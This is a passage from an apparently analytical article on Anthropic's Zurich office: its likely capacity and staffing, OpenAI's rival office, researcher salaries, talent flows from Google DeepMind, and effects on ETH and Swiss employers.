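The figure of about 150 desks is also an estimate, which Netzwoche attributes to property specialists. That is nearly 17 square metres per desk. London's new office has about 18 per person, and CoStar News considered that building larger than 800 people need. The Dublin plans allow less than 10 per person, a density at which the Fraumünsterpost space would hold more than 250 people.

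The number of people already in Zurich is uncertain too. The Tages-Anzeiger found about 20 people who listed AI development jobs at Anthropic in Zurich on LinkedIn. This count misses anyone without an up-to-date profile and anyone in sales or administration, and it may include people who have left. Hogg (2026), in *US-Tech-Gigant Anthropic krallt sich Zürcher Prestigebau*, treated the 20 as the entire Swiss team. If that were right, Zurich would have about 0.4% of Anthropic's staff, which Hogg puts at about 5,000 worldwide.

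About half of the 20 had joined in the previous six months, so hiring had sped up since the office's first year. At that rate, Anthropic would still need about six and a half years to fill the other 130 desks. To fill them sooner, it would have to hire much faster, transfer people from other offices or add more non-research staff. *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) reports advertised salaries of up to 680,000 francs a year, which suggest that Anthropic is at least trying to recruit.

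Some press coverage nevertheless treated the number of desks as a forecast of hiring. Hogg wrote that Anthropic was expanding massively in Switzerland and that the days of a 20-person team would probably soon be over. The German word *Arbeitsplätze* can mean either desks or jobs, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Hogg's summary says that about 150 *Arbeitsplätze* will be created in the first half of 2027, which reads like an announcement of new jobs. But companies often rent more space than they need to avoid moving again in a few years, and they can sublet what they don't use.

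Anthropic has made its London office's capacity a staffing target. Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, told Pollina that "we'll have 800 employees there". The company has given no such target for Zurich, and Netzwoche notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people it wants to employ in the Fraumünsterpost.

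## Competition for researchers in Zurich

To fill a larger office in Zurich, Anthropic has to hire from a small group of researchers whom Google, OpenAI and Meta also want. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in December 2024 with three researchers from Google DeepMind, and all three had left for Meta by the end of June 2025.

### OpenAI's Zurich office

Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had worked together at Google, where they and Houlsby co-wrote the Vision Transformer paper with other colleagues. Beyer and Kolesnikov were Staff Research Scientists at Google DeepMind and Zhai held a more senior post, according to heise's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said its Zurich unit would begin with multimodal research, which is also the speciality of Anthropic's team. In heise's view, OpenAI's offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels had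 less to do with developing new technology. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their Zurich research offices within about ten weeks of each other, with similar aims and with leaders who came from Google's site in the city.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited the three for a new team working on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed their departure. It also reports that Zuckerberg had offered some researchers $100 million. According to The Decoder (2025), Beyer denied receiving a signing bonus of that size. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the very large offers went to a few leaders and were not simple cash bonuses. The three researchers' compensation is not public.

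Beyer also said he would stay in Zurich, so he changed employer twice in about seven months without leaving the city. Any company with an office in or near Zurich can compete for researchers who have settled there.

OpenAI was still hiring in Zurich in September 2026, when it listed a research job there on "data understanding". It advertised another version, marked "MM" (probably for "multimodal"), only in San Francisco. The Zurich office may therefore have moved beyond its original speciality of multimodal research, though one vacancy is weak evidence for that.

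Other OpenAI jobs in Zurich involve customers. A *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*, listed in June 2026, would run projects with governments from London, Zurich or Munich. A *Forward Deployed Engineer*, listed in July, would be based in Zurich, build systems with large customers and spend three days a week in the office. OpenAI thus appears to be adding commercial work to a research office, much as Anthropic began to do the same year.

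It is not publicly known how many people OpenAI employs in Zurich or who took over from the three founders. Most of OpenAI's announced growth in Europe is outside Zurich. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, put its planned hiring in Ireland at 450. If the reports of its new lease are right, Anthropic is expanding in Zurich as well as Dublin.

Anthropic's Zurich office seems to have had a steadier start than OpenAI's. There are no reports that it has lost its leaders, as OpenAI's office did, and in November 2026 Conzett mentioned that its head had recently praised Zurich as an ideal place for AI research. The difference may be partly due to how the two companies first hired there. OpenAI hired a group who already worked together, which gave it a functioning team at once but also allowed Meta to hire the whole group away. Anthropic appointed one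 experienced manager, Houlsby, and recruited around him. The office would still be vulnerable if he left, because some of his recruits might follow him.

### Who else moved to Anthropic in Zurich

Houlsby is the only researcher confirmed to have moved from Google to Anthropic's Zurich office, and no one is confirmed to have moved there from ETH Zurich. Houlsby is also the only Zurich employee named in the office's announcement, which Greater Zurich Area published. The Tages-Anzeiger gave a count of about 20 AI developers, which Netzwoche repeated, but it did not name them or their former employers.

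Some well-known researchers have moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic without any reported connection to Zurich. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, joined Anthropic, and his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, does not link any of them to the Zurich office. Their moves show that Anthropic can attract senior people from DeepMind, but are not evidence of where the Zurich team came from.

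Anthropic's choice of Zurich, and of a Google manager to run the office, suggests that it wanted to recruit locally, but there is much less evidence that it did. Houlsby probably hired at least one person he knew from Google. But Anthropic also recruits from abroad. In its advertisement for the pre-training team, Anthropic (2026) offers to sponsor visas and says it employs an immigration lawyer. A team of 20 could include many former Google staff or very few.

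### What Anthropic offers to pay

Anthropic gave a salary range of 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year in the same advertisement, last published in July 2026. Anthropic's own page for the job had no salary in January. The range attracted press attention in the spring, when The Local calculated that the top of it was more than 56,000 francs a month. By late November Anthropic was looking for similar people in Zurich but no longer stated the pay, according to Benn.

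Benn compares the range with the average for AI engineers in Switzerland, about 113,600 francs according to the job portal Swissdevjobs. The top of Anthropic's range is six times that average and the bottom about two and a half times. The lower multiple is safer to quote because few applicants will get the maximum. But the Swiss average presumably includes many engineers who fit existing models into a company's software, while Anthropic wants people who can help build new ones. Google's pay for senior researchers in Zurich would be a better comparison.

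Anthropic's pay elsewhere gives some idea of how unusual the Zurich range is. Sifted's *Anthropic offers £340k to top AI talent in European hiring spree* (2025) reported the London salary for an Anthropic research engineer and an estimate, from founders, recruiters and investors, of what European start-ups paid for similar work. Amounts in pounds are converted at about 1.09 francs to the pound, the rate at the time.

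| Job | Salary in francs a year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pre-training research, Zurich, 2026 | 280,000–680,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, developer without management duties, New York, 2026 | 254,000–321,000 | Benn |
| Anthropic, research engineer, London, 2025 | 245,000–370,000 | Sifted |
| Similar jobs at European start-ups, 2025 | 98,000–218,000 | Sifted |
| AI engineer, Swiss average | about 113,600 | Benn |

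The table suggests that Anthropic did not open the office to save on salaries, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic pays more in Zurich than in New York, because the jobs and dates differ. Sifted wrote that American companies could hire leading European researchers for a fraction of what they cost in Silicon Valley, but a range that starts at 280,000 francs shows little sign of such a discount in Zurich. Employees may also receive shares. Anthropic mentions in the advertisement that it matches their donations of equity, but doesn't say how much equity comes with the job.

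The economist Michael Siegenthaler told The Local that "a veritable bidding war" seemed to have broken out for the best developers of AI models, and that he did not consider the salaries unrealistic. Mike Schwede, an AI consultant also quoted by The Local, thought only the most experienced specialists could expect such salaries. He said these jobs typically require a doctorate and original publications, and that people who merely apply models are replaceable. Anthropic's formal requirements are lower, but Schwede is probably right about who would get an offer near the top of the range.

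### The wider movement out of Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical staff. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki said Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had gained most from that decline.

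Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information that it compiled in August 2026. It included research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a job title common at AI companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job. Zeki might not have counted Houlsby, who was both a scientist and a manager at DeepMind. Nolan notes that the total may be too low because some people don't publish their career details.

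The published figures don't include a separate count for Zurich. DeepMind began in London and has many of its researchers there, so movements in London could account for most of the regional decline. The 25% covers people who left DeepMind anywhere in the world. Nolan doesn't say how many people left, so 25% could mean, for example, 25 people or 250.

DeepMind's share of hires could also have fallen sharply with only a fairly small fall in its own hiring. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022, a rate that gives growth of about 86% over three years. If hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew as fast, DeepMind would have hired only about 30% fewer people, even though its share fell by 62%, from 49% to 18.6%. The main change would then be that competitors began hiring in a region where DeepMind had once faced few of them.

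Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, whose work is closest to the Zurich team's, made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind during the year and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left, so it would have gained more of these specialists than it lost, although Nolan describes the change as a net loss. For every 100 people who left, about 19 such specialists would have gone and about 31 would have joined. DeepMind might still have lost some of its most experienced ones.

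A year earlier, the American investment firm SignalFire had found that almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). This ratio is now out of date, and it was never a good measure of how many people DeepMind was losing. A small company that is growing fast has many jobs to fill and few employees who could leave, so a lopsided ratio is to be expected. SignalFire's retention rates were much closer, at 80% for Anthropic and 78% for DeepMind among people hired over the previous two years.

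### Why researchers leave

Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the 2026 departures: large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Former staff also disliked the shift from open-ended research to work on Google's Gemini models. The sample is small, and none of the five is known to have worked in Zurich.

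Money probably explains the largest part of the movement. Meta attracted almost as many DeepMind leavers as Anthropic, and it does not present itself as a company founded for AI safety. But Meta reportedly made some of the highest offers in the industry and still came second, so many people must have had other reasons to prefer Anthropic. One reason, also financial, may have been the prospect that Anthropic's shares would rise sharply. The shares began trading in November 2026, so later recruits can no longer get them before the listing.

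DeepMind's publication rules are another possible cause. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in an article that Nolan cites, that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, observed that DeepMind's recruitment had worsened over the same period, but competition had also intensified, so the timing alone can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the competition.

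Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail, wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He blamed the company's leadership for this but praised his direct managers. He believed that research on the security of machine learning should be open by default, and he found that Anthropic agreed. He planned to stay at Anthropic for a year and then decide again. He did not say where he was based or connect the move with Zurich.

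Carlini's reason would apply poorly to most of Houlsby's team. He wrote that people at Anthropic think safety research should be published, but that work on training the best models and designing products should be kept private. The Zurich team mainly does pre-training, so a multimodal researcher who left DeepMind to publish more freely would have had little reason to choose this job. Carlini also said that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

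Anthropic's stated mission influenced some people. Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff and came away fairly confident that they cared about safety. In 2025 Nolan reported that the company's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some leading engineers, and that its employees valued their autonomy. Nolan cited Houlsby as an example of a researcher who had left Google, but did not say that safety was his motive. In the announcement of his appointment, Houlsby said that he wanted colleagues with "a passion for developing AI for the global good", though this is weak evidence of why he himself moved.

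Anthropic's Zurich office let researchers with a home and family in the city work on Claude without moving to London or San Francisco. This helps explain why Anthropic could hire a person who had been in the region for more than a decade, though not why anyone wanted to leave Google.

Employment contracts may have slowed moves from DeepMind to Anthropic. In the same 2025 article, Nolan wrote that DeepMind was reportedly barring some AI researchers by contract from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, while still paying them. Whether any Zurich contracts contained such a clause is not public. If they did, some of Anthropic's hires would have joined its Zurich office months after deciding to leave DeepMind.

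### Effects on ETH and Swiss employers

Nobody appears to have measured how Anthropic's hiring affects ETH Zurich or Swiss companies, so the arguments on both sides rest on indirect evidence.

Supporters of the American offices expect them to bring more talent to the city. Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* presents the arrival of OpenAI and Anthropic as strengthening Zurich's reputation as a leading technology centre. The agency promotes the region, but there is a reasonable argument for its view. An ETH graduate who wants to train very large models no longer has to emigrate. Researchers who come to Zurich for one employer may later join another, start a company or teach.

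The opposing worry is that local employers can't compete. Benn writes that Anthropic's salaries and benefits are intensifying competition for Swiss AI specialists. More specific evidence comes from Britain, where the recruiter Ellis Seder told Sifted that start-ups and somewhat larger young companies would struggle to match salaries of £340,000. Swiss start-ups probably face the same difficulty, since they attract little investment by international standards. Universities have even less room to raise pay, and when a professor leaves, doctoral students lose a supervisor.

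Anthropic's Zurich office is probably too small at present to cause a general shortage of AI researchers in Switzerland. The Local cites the 2026 AI Index Report, according to which Switzerland had 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the highest density in the world. That is roughly 10,000 people in a population of about nine million. Anthropic's 20 would be 0.2% of them, and a team of 150 would be 1.5%. But few people have trained models at the largest scale, and a start-up or an ETH laboratory that depends on one of them could suffer badly if that person left.

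The effect also depends on where the recruits come from. If Anthropic mostly hires from Google, the number of researchers in Zurich hardly changes, and ETH loses no one directly. Less research may be published, however, because Google published the Vision Transformer and PaLI papers while Anthropic keeps most of its comparable work private. Google's stricter publication rules have narrowed that difference. If Anthropic instead hires doctoral students and professors from ETH, the university loses them directly, although some of the students would have left for industry anyway.
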